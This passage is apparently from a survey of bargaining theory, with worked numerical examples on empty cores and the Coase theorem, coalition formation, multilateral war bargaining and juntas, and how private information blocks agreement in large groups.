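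Suppose the firms agree on $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C get $35,250 together but could make $36,000 without A, so they leave, with B taking $10,000 and C taking $26,000. A is back to $3,000. A and B now have $13,000 between them but could make $15,000 together, so B leaves C for A. Then C can win A back, and so on.

If the factories are liable, C can insist that they close, and it then earns $40,000. They could offer at most their joint profit of $15,000 for permission to operate, but their pollution would cost C $16,000. They therefore close, and no coalition can upset this outcome. Efficiency thus depends on who holds the rights, contrary to the Coase theorem. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, quotes Aivazian and Callen's conclusion that the theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty".

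In a reply in the same issue, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted their arithmetic but expected the firms to behave differently. He worked through six rounds of new contracts in which the pairs formed in a fixed order and split each gain equally. The firms' profits averaged $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would earn more under the original three-way agreement, so they have a reason to stop making new contracts. The averages depend on his assumptions, but any sequence of two-party contracts yields $39,000 a period in total, less than a three-way agreement would, so some three-way agreement is always better for everyone.

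This shows that endless switching is a poor outcome for all three, but not which firm should get the extra $1,000. A firm may also still leave if it expects to gain before the others respond. Coase did not insist on this argument and relied more on the terms of the contract. Aivazian and Callen's firms could drop an agreement whenever they liked, whereas real contracts usually run for a set time and penalise those who break them. No firm would gain by leaving if A and B each promised to pay C $10,000 a period for reopening, and C promised to pay $20,000 a period to any firm it left out of a new two-party deal.

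Coase also thought it pointless to study a world without transaction costs for its own sake. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, take him to mean that transaction costs would make an empty core rarer. They describe Aivazian and Callen's 2003 reply that these costs make an empty core more likely if the cost of forming a coalition grows faster than its membership. Suppose the three-way gain were $6,100, just enough for a non-empty core, and that a coalition of x members cost 100x² dollars to form. Each pair would then gain $3,600 after costs. The three-way agreement would have to yield $5,400 to satisfy every pair, but it would yield only $5,200. A fixed cost per agreement makes an empty core less likely, and a fixed cost per member makes no difference.

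### Which coalitions form

When the core is empty, theorists again need a bargaining procedure to predict what the parties will do. *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) extends the alternating-offers game to coalitions. A proposer names a coalition and a division of what that coalition can earn. If all its members accept, they leave with their shares and the remaining parties continue bargaining. If any member refuses, the first to refuse makes a proposal in the next round. Akira Okada's 1996 version chooses each new proposer at random and ends the game once one coalition has formed. Both focus on stationary equilibria.

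*The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) gives an example with three very patient parties, where any pair can earn 0.9 and the whole group can earn 1. The proposer offers one partner 0.3, keeps 0.6 and leaves the third party with nothing. Shares of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 would be better for all three. But the third party would refuse 0.04, because it expects 0.3 on average from a new round in which it may be the proposer or the chosen partner.

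In Aivazian and Callen's example, the same rules would give the proposer a gain of $2,667, its partner $1,333 and the third firm nothing. Including the third firm would add $1,000 to the total, but the proposer would have to give up another $1,333. In general, if all three parties can gain 1 together and any pair can gain a, including the third party adds 1 − a to the total, but the proposer has to give it a/3. Proposers therefore always form pairs if a is above 3/4. They always include everyone if a is no more than 2/3. Between those values they sometimes form pairs and sometimes include everyone. With a = 0.7, for example, they form pairs a third of the time.

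These firms agree at once but waste a fifth of the possible gain, so an empty core can lead to inefficiency without any cycling. The waste falls from 0.2 when a pair earns 0.8 to 0.1 when it earns 0.9, and to zero when a pair can take everything, as under majority rule.

Ray proves two general results for the model in which the first to refuse proposes next, assuming that the parties are very patient and that two coalitions always earn more merged than apart. The outcome is efficient whoever proposes first if and only if no coalition earns more per head than the whole group. If the core is empty, the outcome is inefficient whoever proposes first.

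Bargaining can be inefficient even when the core is non-empty. Suppose an employer can produce 1 with either of two workers and 1.3 with both, while the workers produce nothing without the employer. A division that gives the employer 0.9 and each worker 0.2 is in the core. But a worker who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and can get about half of the 1 that the worker and employer produce together. Each worker therefore asks for 0.5. The employer keeps 0.5 by hiring one worker and would keep only 0.3 by hiring both, so one worker stays unemployed and the extra 0.3 is lost. If only the employer could make offers, she would hire both workers and keep everything.

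The same model can produce delay. Suppose there are three strong parties and one weak one, and only pairs can earn anything. Two strong parties earn 100 together, while a strong party and the weak one earn 50. With δ = 0.9, a strong party accepts no less than 47.4, so the weak party could keep at most 2.6 from an offer that is accepted. It does better by making an offer it knows the others will refuse. Two strong parties then pair off, and the weak party bargains with the remaining one on equal terms for an average of 25, worth 22.5 today. Ray attaches little importance to this delay, because it would disappear if the weak party could pass instead of making an offer.

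### Coalitions that keep negotiating

After two of three parties form a coalition, all three could still gain by admitting the third. Okada's 2000 model lets them keep bargaining, with the existing agreement in force until they replace it. The coalition then grows until the outcome is efficient, which takes at most n − 1 rounds for n parties. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) reports that renegotiation always leads to the grand coalition of all parties if they can keep bargaining after carrying out an agreement.

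In Gomes (1999), *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions*, three parties can buy one another's assets for cash and keep trading while any gain remains. The game has a single stationary outcome, which is always efficient, even where the core is empty. Efficiency depends on a buyer being able to make one party an offer that holds whether or not the other party accepts. If each sale requires both parties to accept, costly delays can return.

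Renegotiation can make the division less fair. When any pair earns 0.5 in Okada's model, three patient parties who can't renegotiate agree on equal thirds. If they can renegotiate, the proposer forms a pair with one party first, and the two then admit the third. The final shares are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. The proposer gains because the partner accepts less at first, expecting a share of the later gain.

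### Cyclic preferences without payments

Delay can be more serious when the parties cannot pay one another. Suppose A, B and C must choose one of three plans by majority vote, and their preferences form a cycle, as in the agenda setter's example. Each party values its favourite plan at 1, its second choice at c and its last choice at zero. A lottery picks a proposer in each round, and the parties get nothing until they agree.

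If c = 0.6, the parties agree immediately. The proposer suggests its favourite, which is the second choice of one other party. That party accepts because it gets 0.6 now, while a new round would give it an average of at most (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.53.

If c = 0.2, immediate agreement is worth 0.4 on average, so no party would accept its second choice, worth 0.2, if agreement were certain in the next round. In the symmetric stationary equilibrium, a party whose second choice is proposed accepts just often enough to make waiting worth 0.2 as well. With δ = 0.9, the parties agree in only 11% of rounds, and each party's expected payoff is 0.22 instead of the 0.40 from immediate agreement. Shorter rounds don't help, because the chance of agreement in each round falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

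The majority cycle is the same in both cases, so the cycle alone does not determine whether talks drag on. With c above 1/2, accepting a second choice is better than gambling on the next round. If the parties could pay one another, they would agree in the first round even with c = 0.2, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

### When outsiders affect what a coalition earns

The core assumes that v(S) does not depend on what the other parties do. This assumption fails when an agreement has externalities, so a coalition that leaves must predict how the rest will regroup. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) studies regions that can each reduce pollution affecting them all. In its example, every region benefits from the total contribution, and a coalition of s regions does best when each member contributes s units, at a cost to that member of s²/2.

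If four regions all cooperate, they contribute 16 units in total and each gets 16 − 8 = 8. If one commits to staying out first, the other three still do best by cooperating with each other. They contribute nine units in total and the outsider contributes one, so the outsider gets 9.5 and the others get 5.5 each. The first region to move therefore stays out, even though all four have full information and can sign binding agreements. Together they get 26 instead of the 32 they would get if all four cooperated.

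Five regions cooperate fully. If one left, the remaining four would split into groups of one and three, and the leaver would get 10.5 instead of 12.5. The next groups to cooperate fully have eight and thirteen regions, so adding a party can make full agreement either harder or easier. Ray and Vohra also prove that the regions always achieve more than the largest surplus available to a group half their size, which limits the loss.

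### Weaker standards of stability

Game theorists have proposed other standards for judging divisions when the core is empty. Each gives up part of what the core requires.

The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall of any coalition from v(S) as small as possible. In Aivazian and Callen's example, equal division of the $5,000 gain gives each pair $3,333, which is $667 less than the $4,000 it could have. No other division makes the largest shortfall smaller. Equal division is therefore stable only if breaking away costs a coalition at least $667. The cost c needed to deter a bare majority is likewise the minimum cost of breaking away that keeps a division stable.

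The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, minimises the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on until one division is left. It exists whenever v(N) is enough to give every party its reversion point. For the three polluting and polluted firms, it also divides the gain equally. For the three warehouse firms, whose core contains many divisions, it gives A $35 million, B $30 million and C $25 million, which reflects A's better alternatives. But if the core is empty, some coalition can still do better by leaving than by accepting the nucleolus. A mediator could propose it as a compromise, but could not be sure that the parties would accept it.

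Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's bargaining set, from 1964, discounts a threat to leave if the threatened party can counter it. Suppose the firms share the $5,000 gain equally and A threatens to leave C and pair with B. A needs more than $1,667 to benefit, so it can offer B at most $2,333. C can match that offer and still keep its own $1,667, so A's threat does not count. Equal division is in the bargaining set because a firm can counter every such threat. The set also includes an agreement in which A and B gain $2,000 each and C gains nothing, so it does not guarantee an efficient outcome.

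### What can hold an agreement in place

Even when the core is empty, the parties may sign an agreement and keep it. Coase's penalties of $10,000 and $20,000 are far larger than needed to hold the firms to a three-way agreement. Guzzini and Palestrini report Peter Bernholz's finding that contracts also end the cycle if breaking them requires the consent of everyone who signed.

A bad reputation can have a similar effect. In Guzzini and Palestrini's own model, the firms can break contracts, but each broken contract makes a firm's next agreement more expensive. If this cost rises steeply enough, a three-way agreement is stable, and a pair that has formed will then add the third firm. They proved this only for Aivazian and Callen's example and do not claim the firms will reach an efficient agreement in the first place.

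Laboratory evidence suggests that an empty core makes bargaining harder. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) compared games with and without a core. When the core was empty, participants reached inefficient agreements significantly more often and went through more rounds of cycling, especially if the rules left it unclear who held which rights.

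Binding contracts can also preserve an inefficient agreement. If B and C sign first and add heavy penalties for any change, the three firms' combined total will stay at $39,000 a period. To reach $40,000, B and C must be able to reopen their contract by mutual consent and let A join.

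## Wars among three or more parties with full information

Fearon's argument that two fully informed states can always find a settlement better than war depends on there being only one possible war between them. Three states could fight any of three wars between two of them, or one involving all three. A settlement keeps the peace only if no state would do better by starting one of these wars.

The core similarly requires that no coalition can gain by leaving. But a coalition that leaves gets only what its members can earn on their own, while a state that wins a war may decide matters for every state, including those that didn't fight.

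### One policy and several possible wars

In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2017) modelled three states that disagree over a policy, such as how to handle Iran's nuclear programme. The possible policies lie on a line. State 1 wants the policy at 0, state 2 wants s₂ and state 3 wants s₃, which is furthest from 0. A state's loss is the distance between the final policy and the one it wants. All three know each other's aims, military capabilities and costs of war, and a settlement binds them once they all accept it.

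Gallop has a neutral mediator make the proposal so that the choice of proposer doesn't affect the result. If any policy would prevent war, the mediator proposes one. Each state then either accepts or attacks another state. If only two are fighting, the third can join or stay out. The winner sets the policy it wants. A state's chance of winning is its share of the combined capabilities of those fighting.

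In Gallop's main example, three equally strong states want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. Fighting a war subtracts 0.125 from the first state's payoff, 0.5 from the second's and 0.1 from the third's. In the first case, the third state stays out of any war between the other two.

- If state 1 attacks state 2, the policy will be 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. State 1's average loss is 0.25, or 0.375 with the cost of war, so it accepts nothing above 0.375.
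- If state 3 attacks state 1, the policy will be 0 or 1. State 3's average loss is 0.5, or 0.6 with the cost of war, so it accepts nothing below 0.4.

No policy satisfies both states. Two states would both compare the proposal with the same war, but here state 1 has in mind a war that would produce 0.25 on average, while state 3 has in mind one that would produce 0.5. Their costs of war add up to 0.225, too little to bridge the gap of 0.25. With capabilities k and costs c, the general condition for this conflict is

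c₁ + c₃ < s₃k₃/(k₁ + k₃) − s₂k₂/(k₁ + k₂).

The gap is even wider if state 3 can attack state 2 while state 1 stays out. State 3's average loss would then be only 0.25 plus 0.1, so it would reject anything below 0.65.

### When the third state would join

A state that stays out of a war still has to live with the winner's policy. If states 1 and 2 fight and state 3 stays out, state 3's expected loss is 0.75. If it joins, each state has a one-third chance of winning, and state 3's expected loss falls to 0.6 (0.5 plus the 0.1 cost of fighting), so it chooses to fight.

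State 1 knows this, so it expects an attack on state 2 to become a three-way war, in which it would lose 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. It now accepts any policy up to 0.625. State 1 would also join a war between the other two, so state 3 can't insist on 0.65 and its minimum remains 0.4. State 2 would lose so much in a war that it accepts any policy between 0 and 1. Any policy from 0.4 to 0.625 therefore prevents war.

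Gallop applies this reasoning to the Taiwan Strait. He argues that if China could fight Taiwan alone, no policy acceptable to Taiwan and the United States would satisfy it, but that China tolerates a compromise because it expects the United States to intervene.

The threat of intervention doesn't always prevent war. In another of Gallop's examples, state 2 is three times as strong as each of the others and wants a policy of 0.1, while states 1 and 3 still want 0 and 1. War lowers state 2's payoff by 0.5 and the others' by 0.1 each. If state 1 attacks state 2, state 3 will join. The chances of winning are then 1/5 for state 1, 3/5 for state 2 and 1/5 for state 3, so state 1's expected loss is 0.06 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.36. It would rather fight both states than accept a policy above 0.36. But state 3 can attack state 1 while state 2 stays out, so state 3 accepts nothing below 0.4. No proposal can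 prevent war, even though all three states are fully informed and would keep to a settlement. Gallop points out that a mistake might help in such cases, for example if a state overestimated a moderate rival's strength.

The states in this model fight separately even when all three are at war. Gallop also examined formal alliances that give two states fighting together an extra advantage. A large enough advantage eliminates war. A smaller one makes war less likely, but the wars that do occur tend to have more participants.

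### How common such wars might be

Gallop calculated the outcome for 6,888,000 combinations of capabilities, costs and preferred policies. War occurred in 75,051 of them, about 1.1%. It was more common when the states wanted very different policies, and less common when their capabilities were unequal. A higher cost of war could make war more or less likely, because it makes a state more willing to compromise but less likely to deter others by joining.

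The 1.1% depends on which combinations Gallop chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real disputes lead to war. He describes eight possible costs for each state, which would give about 28.2 million combinations, but the total he reports matches five costs per state.

Gallop found that actual military disputes between states became wars with a probability of 0.15 when they involved more than two states, compared with 0.02 when they involved only two. With exactly three states, the probability was about 0.1. These are raw correlations, and the larger number of states could be a result of the danger instead of its cause. A dispute that is heading for war may attract allies, and a more serious dispute may involve more states from the start.

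Gallop (2015) extended the model to any number of states and to other types of policy in his dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory*. He reports that the results held and in many cases became stronger.

### Too many groups to pay

The states in Gallop's model can't pay one another to accept a policy. Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, studied a society in which such payments are possible and binding. The society can divide a budget, such as oil revenue, in any way. But a group whose members share a visible characteristic, such as class, region, religion or ethnicity, can fight the rest of society for the whole budget, and the losers get nothing. Each side chooses how much effort its members make, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

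Small groups are more dangerous in this model than their numbers suggest. If 10% of the population wins the budget, each member gets ten times the average share, so they have good reason to fight hard. Suppose that doubling a person's effort makes it four times as costly (a quadratic cost), and that fighting destroys none of the budget. A group that makes up a fraction m of the population then wins with probability

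p = √m / (√m + √(1 − m)).

The group expects (p + p²)/2 of the budget after subtracting the cost of its effort. The last column below shows the groups' total demand if every group in the society were that size.

| Group's share of population | Chance of winning | Share of budget expected from fighting | Total demanded by all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 33.3% | 41% | 29.3% | 88% |
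| 25% | 37% | 25% | 100% |
| 20% | 33% | 22.2% | 111% |
| 10% | 25% | 15.6% | 156% |
| 1% | 9% | 5.0% | 498% |

If everyone gets an equal share, groups smaller than a quarter of the population would rather fight. A society can always prevent any one of these conflicts by giving the group a larger share. For example, a group of 10% expects to get 15.6% of the budget by fighting, and the rest of society expects 65.6%. The effort both sides put into fighting uses up the equivalent of the remaining 18.8%. Giving the group 16% would therefore make both sides better off than war. But if there are ten such groups, the society can't give 16% to each.

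Ray proved that peace is impossible if the groups below the threshold include a balanced collection, in the sense used in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. In that case, the society can't buy peace by paying a few people who belong to all the threatening groups. Five separate groups of 20%, for example, have no members in common. If the only threats came instead from two overlapping groups of 20%, paying an extra 2.2% of the budget to their shared members would satisfy both groups.

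Payments designed to address one division may do nothing about another. A transfer to the poor also helps northerners if most of the poor live in the north, but it leaves northerners as a group no better off if the north and south have the same mix of rich and poor.

The threatening groups needn't cover the whole population. Ray remarks that six separate groups, each with 10% of the population, are enough to make conflict inevitable. By his formula, however, six such groups demand about 94% of the budget, which leaves 6% for everyone else. Seven are needed, because they demand about 109%. Six would be enough if the remaining 40% of the population could also fight as one group, because that group would demand another 33%.

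Peace is easier to reach when fighting would destroy more of the budget, but how much destruction is necessary depends on the size of the groups. Five groups of 20% would accept equal shares if fighting destroyed at least 10% of the budget. A hundred groups of 1% would do so only if it destroyed about 80%.

These calculations assume that each group can make its members contribute to the fight, that it would be the only attacker, and that everyone else would stay united against it. If ten groups of 10% all attacked at once, they could not each get 15.6% of the budget. Ray acknowledges that the rest of society might split after the first attack. He conjectures, but does not prove, that this would not change his results.

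### Conflicts over public goods

The result is different if the society can spend its budget only on public goods, such as schools that teach in one group's language. Being in a smaller group doesn't increase what each member gets from such schools, so small groups have no extra reason to fight.

Suppose 60% of the population speaks one language and 40% another, and schools in a person's own language are worth 1 to her. The budget is best spent on the majority's schools, and the majority can then compensate the minority until everyone gains 0.6. By fighting, a member of the majority could expect 0.48 and a member of the minority 0.28, so neither group attacks. Ray proved that a peaceful division always exists if everyone outside a potential fighting group can also act as a group with its own public good.

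This result depends on compensation. Ray doubts, for instance, that any payment could persuade Indian Muslims to accept a Hindu state. He therefore expects lasting conflict over private resources and over public goods that money can't compensate for, but expects settlements over schools or clinics. He had no data to test this prediction.

### Why other models predict peace

In Krainin's (2014) model of three fully informed players, presented in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, war never happens and a stable arrangement always exists. The threat of war determines which alliances form. A stronger ally makes a more effective threat against the third player, but also demands a larger share of what the alliance gets.

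Gallop likewise found that if his three states are dividing a good instead of choosing a policy, there is always a division they all prefer to war. Suppose they are equally strong, the good is worth 1 and war costs each of them 0.1. A state that stayed out of a war would get nothing, so all three would fight, and each could expect 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.23. They would all do better by dividing the good equally. If two could fight for the whole good while the third stayed out, each could expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, from attacking. Giving all three states that much would take 1.2, which is more than the good is worth.

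In a dispute over policy, a state may stay out of a war because it can live with either winner's choice, so two-sided wars are possible. The mediator also has to propose the same policy to everyone, so it can't offer 0.375 to state 1 and 0.4 to state 3.

Gallop considers policy disputes more dangerous than disputes over resources, while Ray concludes the opposite. They disagree about policies because the groups in Ray's model can pay one another and the states in Gallop's can't. Ray, too, expects conflict where money can't compensate the losers.

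Gallop's and Ray's conclusions about resources differ partly because of the number of parties. Three equal groups in Ray's model would together demand only 88% of the budget, so his model also allows peace among three. With quadratic costs, conflict becomes unavoidable only when there are five or more equal groups. Another reason is that Gallop's states have fixed strength, while members of Ray's small groups fight harder because each has more to win.

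The outcome also depends on who can attack whom. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao, 2020) presents a basic model in which a central state has separate disputes with a western and an eastern neighbour, which are too far apart to fight each other. Suppose the western neighbour has a 40% chance of winning a province worth 100, and war would cost it 10. The central state offers it 30, which is what it expects from war, and it accepts. The central state does the same in the east. Peace is the only equilibrium because each settlement has to be better than only one war.

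This peace can fail when the two disputes affect each other. Suppose the eastern dispute is over a province worth 200. Because a quick victory in the west would free the central state's troops, fighting there would on average raise its chance of winning in the east from 50% to 66%, a gain worth 32. Nakao shows that the central state then prefers war in the west as long as the two sides there would lose less than 32 in total by fighting. It gains at the expense of its eastern neighbour, which has no part in the western talks. In this version of the model, only the eastern neighbour knows how much it would lose by fighting, but under Nakao's simplest assumptions this does not affect the calculation.

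### The fear of being the next victim

All these models assume that the parties can make binding settlements. In *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) studied ruling groups that cannot. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) model a junta whose members share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. A coalition with more power than everyone else combined can remove the others without risk or loss. The survivors can then turn on one another, and mistrust of this kind can keep the peace.

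Suppose X, Y and Z have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third. But if X and Y removed Z, Y would then remove X, who is weaker. The weaker member of any pair would be the next one removed and therefore refuses to attack, so all three remain in office.

The same reasoning can protect or endanger a member of a larger junta. With powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, the three weaker members, whose combined power is 21, could remove the strongest. But the member with 11 could then remove the members with 7 and 3, so those two refuse to take part. With powers of 10, 5, 4 and 3, the three weaker members can safely remove the strongest because they know that none of them will attack afterwards.

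Polborn and Polborn found that this protection is fragile when the stronger side doesn't always win. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power. If two of three equally strong members attack the third, they have an 80% chance of winning, and each then has an even chance against the other. Each attacker therefore has a 40% chance of ending up with everything, which is better than keeping a third of the total. So they attack, even though they know they will fight each other next.

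Members X, Y and Z, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, are no longer safe either. Y and Z would defeat X with a probability of 90%, and Y would then have a 39% chance of beating Z. Y's overall chance of winning is 35%, slightly better than its present share of 33%, so it joins the attack on X.

When the stronger side almost always wins, X refuses an alliance with Y because it fears being attacked next, but Y can start the war alone. Suppose each side's chance of winning depends on the eighth power of its strength. If Y attacks Z, X can no longer choose peace, because the winner will attack X next. X has a 3% chance of ending up with everything if it stays out and a 9% chance if it joins Y, so it joins. Y then has an 85% chance, which is far better than its present share. Polborn and Polborn found that few distributions of power among three members are stable, and that which ones are stable depends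 on how reliably the stronger side wins.

The members can't pay one another to keep the peace, and fighting destroys nothing in the basic model. Making war destructive doesn't necessarily prevent it. In one example, members with 10%, 40% and 50% of the power stay at peace when fighting destroys nothing. If fights between evenly matched sides are very destructive, the two strongest would leave each other alone once the weakest was gone. The 50% member therefore attacks the 10% member, and the 40% member stays out.

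In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, binding promises would also remove the protection a party gets from its rivals' mistrust of each other. X and Y, with powers of 3 and 4, could agree to remove Z and never attack each other. X's share would rise from 25% to 43%, and Y's from 33% to 57%. But if members could also make binding deals about how to divide the benefits, the core would be empty, as it is whenever any two of three parties can take everything without loss.

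## Private information as the number of parties grows

In most of the models so far, the parties know what everyone would gain or lose from an agreement. Real parties often know this only about themselves, and may have reason to misreport it. Fearon accepted private information as one reason why two states might fight. Private information usually wastes part of the surplus between two parties, but it can waste almost all of it when many parties must all consent.

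### The limit for two parties

In the house sale, suppose the lowest price the owner would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay could each be anywhere from $250,000 to $400,000. Each party knows only their own limit and can't infer anything about the other's from it.

If the price depends on the limit the buyer reports, he has reason to understate it. He has no such reason if he pays the owner's limit, which is the lowest amount he could have reported and still bought the house. Similarly, the owner will report honestly if she receives the buyer's limit, which is the highest amount she could have reported and still sold. If the owner's true limit is $300,000 and the buyer's is $340,000, he pays $300,000 and she receives $340,000. Someone else has to provide the other $40,000, which is the entire surplus.

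Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that any voluntary procedure that always leads to a sale when there is a surplus needs an outside subsidy. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales fail. If all limits in the range are equally likely, the best unsubsidized procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $37,500 above the owner's, and it achieves 84% of the possible surplus on average.

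The theorem applies only if the parties are unsure whether a sale is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the owner would accept $320,000 and the buyer would pay it, they could trade at that price. Even when they are unsure, McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can achieve at least half the possible gains if the seller's median limit is below the buyer's. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects what they would pay by enough.

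### When everyone must consent

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies proposals that require unanimous consent. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose if the proposal passed, and these values are independent of one another. Under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient agreement goes to zero as the number of parties grows. The paper gives an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that agreement is efficient.

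Suppose the owners of n farms are deciding whether to build a flood wall that would protect all the farms and cost $25 per farm. Each farm would gain either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and only its owner knows which. The owners are risk-neutral, and each can veto any plan that would leave him worse off on average. Payments need to cover the cost only on average, since a bank or insurer could absorb surpluses and shortfalls. The expected gain is $50 per farm, so the wall is almost certainly worth building when n is large.

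The group runs short of money for these reasons:

1. An owner who would gain nothing will veto any plan that charges him.
2. An owner who would gain $100 can therefore avoid paying by claiming to gain nothing. This lie costs him something only if it stops the wall, which means that his report has to be pivotal. If his report is pivotal 8% of the time, he will tell the truth only if he pays no more than $8 on average.
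3. Suppose the group builds the wall when a certain number of owners report a gain. One owner's report is pivotal only if the others are exactly one short of that number. The number of farms that gain varies more in a larger group, so any particular number becomes less likely. Its probability is at most about 0.8/√n.
4. About n/2 owners gain from the wall, and each will pay at most $100 × 0.8/√n on average. The group can therefore collect at most about $40√n, while the wall costs $25n.

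With 100 times as many farms, the group can collect ten times as much money, but the wall costs 100 times as much.

| Farms | Cost of the wall | Highest chance of being pivotal | Most the group can collect on average | Chance of building under the best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $250 | 25% | $123 | 49% |
| 100 | $2,500 | 8% | $398 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | $25,000 | 2.5% | $1,261 | practically zero |

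The chance of building falls even faster than the chance of being pivotal. With 100 farms, the group would collect the most by building whenever at least 50 owners reported a gain. It would then build 54% of the time and spend about $1,350 on average, but collect an average of only $398. To cover its costs, it can build only when at least 62 owners report a gain, and sometimes when exactly 61 do. With 1,000 farms, about 624 owners would have to report a gain, which practically never happens, even though the wall is worth building if only 250 farms gain from it.

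A cleverer decision rule would not help. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, proved that the parties have the most influence when their information follows the same pattern and a simple majority decides. The reason is that one decision cannot depend strongly on each of many independent reports. Neeman (2004) uses the same fact in his proof in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*. A farm's influence is how much its report changes the chance of building. In this example, the squares of all the farms' influences add up to at most 1 under any rule. So at most 100 farms can have an influence of 10 percentage points or more, even in a group of a million. If all n farms have the same influence, it is at most 1/√n.

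Neeman reports that Mailath and Postlewaite's original proof gave an upper limit on the probability of agreement that falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), and that Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky later tightened this to n^(−1/2). These limits are general, and the farms' probability of agreement is much lower.

The problem arises only if some parties might gain less than their share of the cost. If every farm were certain to gain at least $25, the group could charge each one $25 and build the wall.

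### Compensation and coercion

*Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) reached a similar conclusion about a firm that must compensate local residents before opening a polluting plant. Suppose the plant would earn $75 per resident, and each resident would suffer either $100 of harm or none, with equal probability. A resident who would suffer no harm can still demand $100, and he loses by doing so only if his claim stops the plant from opening.

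This is the flood wall problem with the signs reversed, so the probabilities are the same. The plant opens 49% of the time with ten residents and 1.6% of the time with 100, although it would earn $75 per resident and do an average of only $50 of harm to each. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) attributes the result to each resident's strong bargaining position. The firm has to pay unharmed residents enough that they have no reason to claim harm.

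Both results assume that one party's value gives no information about another's. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) relaxes this assumption. In its model, people may know a lot about their neighbours' values, but a person's own value gives almost no information about the average value in a large group. The procedure is anonymous, meaning the decision depends only on how many people report each value.

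Lehrer and Neeman proved that as such a group grows, both the decision and each person's payment stop depending on what people report. The group therefore cannot direct compensation to those who would lose from a change, and it cannot afford to compensate everyone. If people have a veto, the amount of change shrinks to nothing. If they have no veto and the change goes ahead, it makes some of them worse off against their will.

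In one example, three quarters of the people gain 1 from a reform and a quarter lose 1, and next-door neighbours tend to have similar values. The reform is almost certainly efficient in a large group. But if there is a limit on what anyone can be made to pay, the probability that the reform is adopted still goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of people.

The farms could avoid this by giving up their vetoes. Suppose they charge every farm $25 and build the wall if at least a quarter of the owners vote for it. Owners who would be $75 better off with the wall vote yes, and the others vote no. A group of 1,000 farms would almost always build the wall and gain about $25,000 in total, but about 500 of them would lose $25 each. Those losses are the external cost that Buchanan and Tullock associated with decision rules that require less agreement. Norman (2002), in *Efficient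 Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, notes that Ledyard and Palfrey found simple votes with equal cost shares to be nearly efficient in large groups.

Lehrer and Neeman cite American oil fields as evidence that large groups struggle to agree. When several companies pump from the same field, they can usually get more out of it by running it as a single operation. The industry broadly accepted this, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, up to 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint operation.

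This fits the theory but doesn't show that private information was the cause. Some companies may have been holdouts, which Lehrer and Neeman's model excludes by assuming that people object only to agreements that would make them worse off.

They suggest that large groups should leave decisions to smaller ones, such as elected representatives. Each of ten representatives is more likely to be pivotal than each of 1,000 voters, but the representatives still have to find out what the voters want.

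### Costs that do not grow with the group

Parties could not misreport their values if they had to prove them, and AI agents that others can inspect might be able to provide such proof. Otherwise, the difficulty of reaching agreement depends largely on how the cost changes as the group grows. In the flood wall example, each additional farm adds $25 to the cost. If the total cost is fixed instead, a larger group makes agreement easier.

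Suppose the wall costs $500 however many farms it protects. Under the best procedure, the chance of building it is 13% with ten farms, 70% with 100 and 92% with 1,000. Each owner still becomes less likely to be pivotal as the group grows, but the total the group can collect rises.

Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, attribute the general result to Hellwig (2003), who showed that if the cost stays fixed, the probability of building approaches 1 as the number of parties, n, grows. Xi and Xie extend this result to costs that grow more slowly than √n. Their procedures come close to full efficiency in large groups and cover the cost on average. Each party does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do, and no party is worse off than at the reversion point. The designer needs to know only a few statistics about the parties' values, such as averages, rather than how likely each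 possible value is.

This could help a large group pay for a shared technical standard or a piece of software. It is less useful for a reform that would harm, say, a tenth of the parties, because the total compensation those parties need grows in proportion to the size of the group.

### Goods that a group can withhold

Large markets in ordinary goods avoid the flood wall problem. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, found that when buyers and sellers privately know their own values, the expected inefficiency under the best procedures falls as the number of traders increases. A buyer among thousands has almost no effect on the price, so he gains little by understating his value. He also goes without the good if he refuses to pay, whereas an owner who refuses to pay for a flood wall still gets the protection. The market solution therefore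 works only if the parties can split the negotiation into separate trades, which they usually can't do with a treaty or a constitution.

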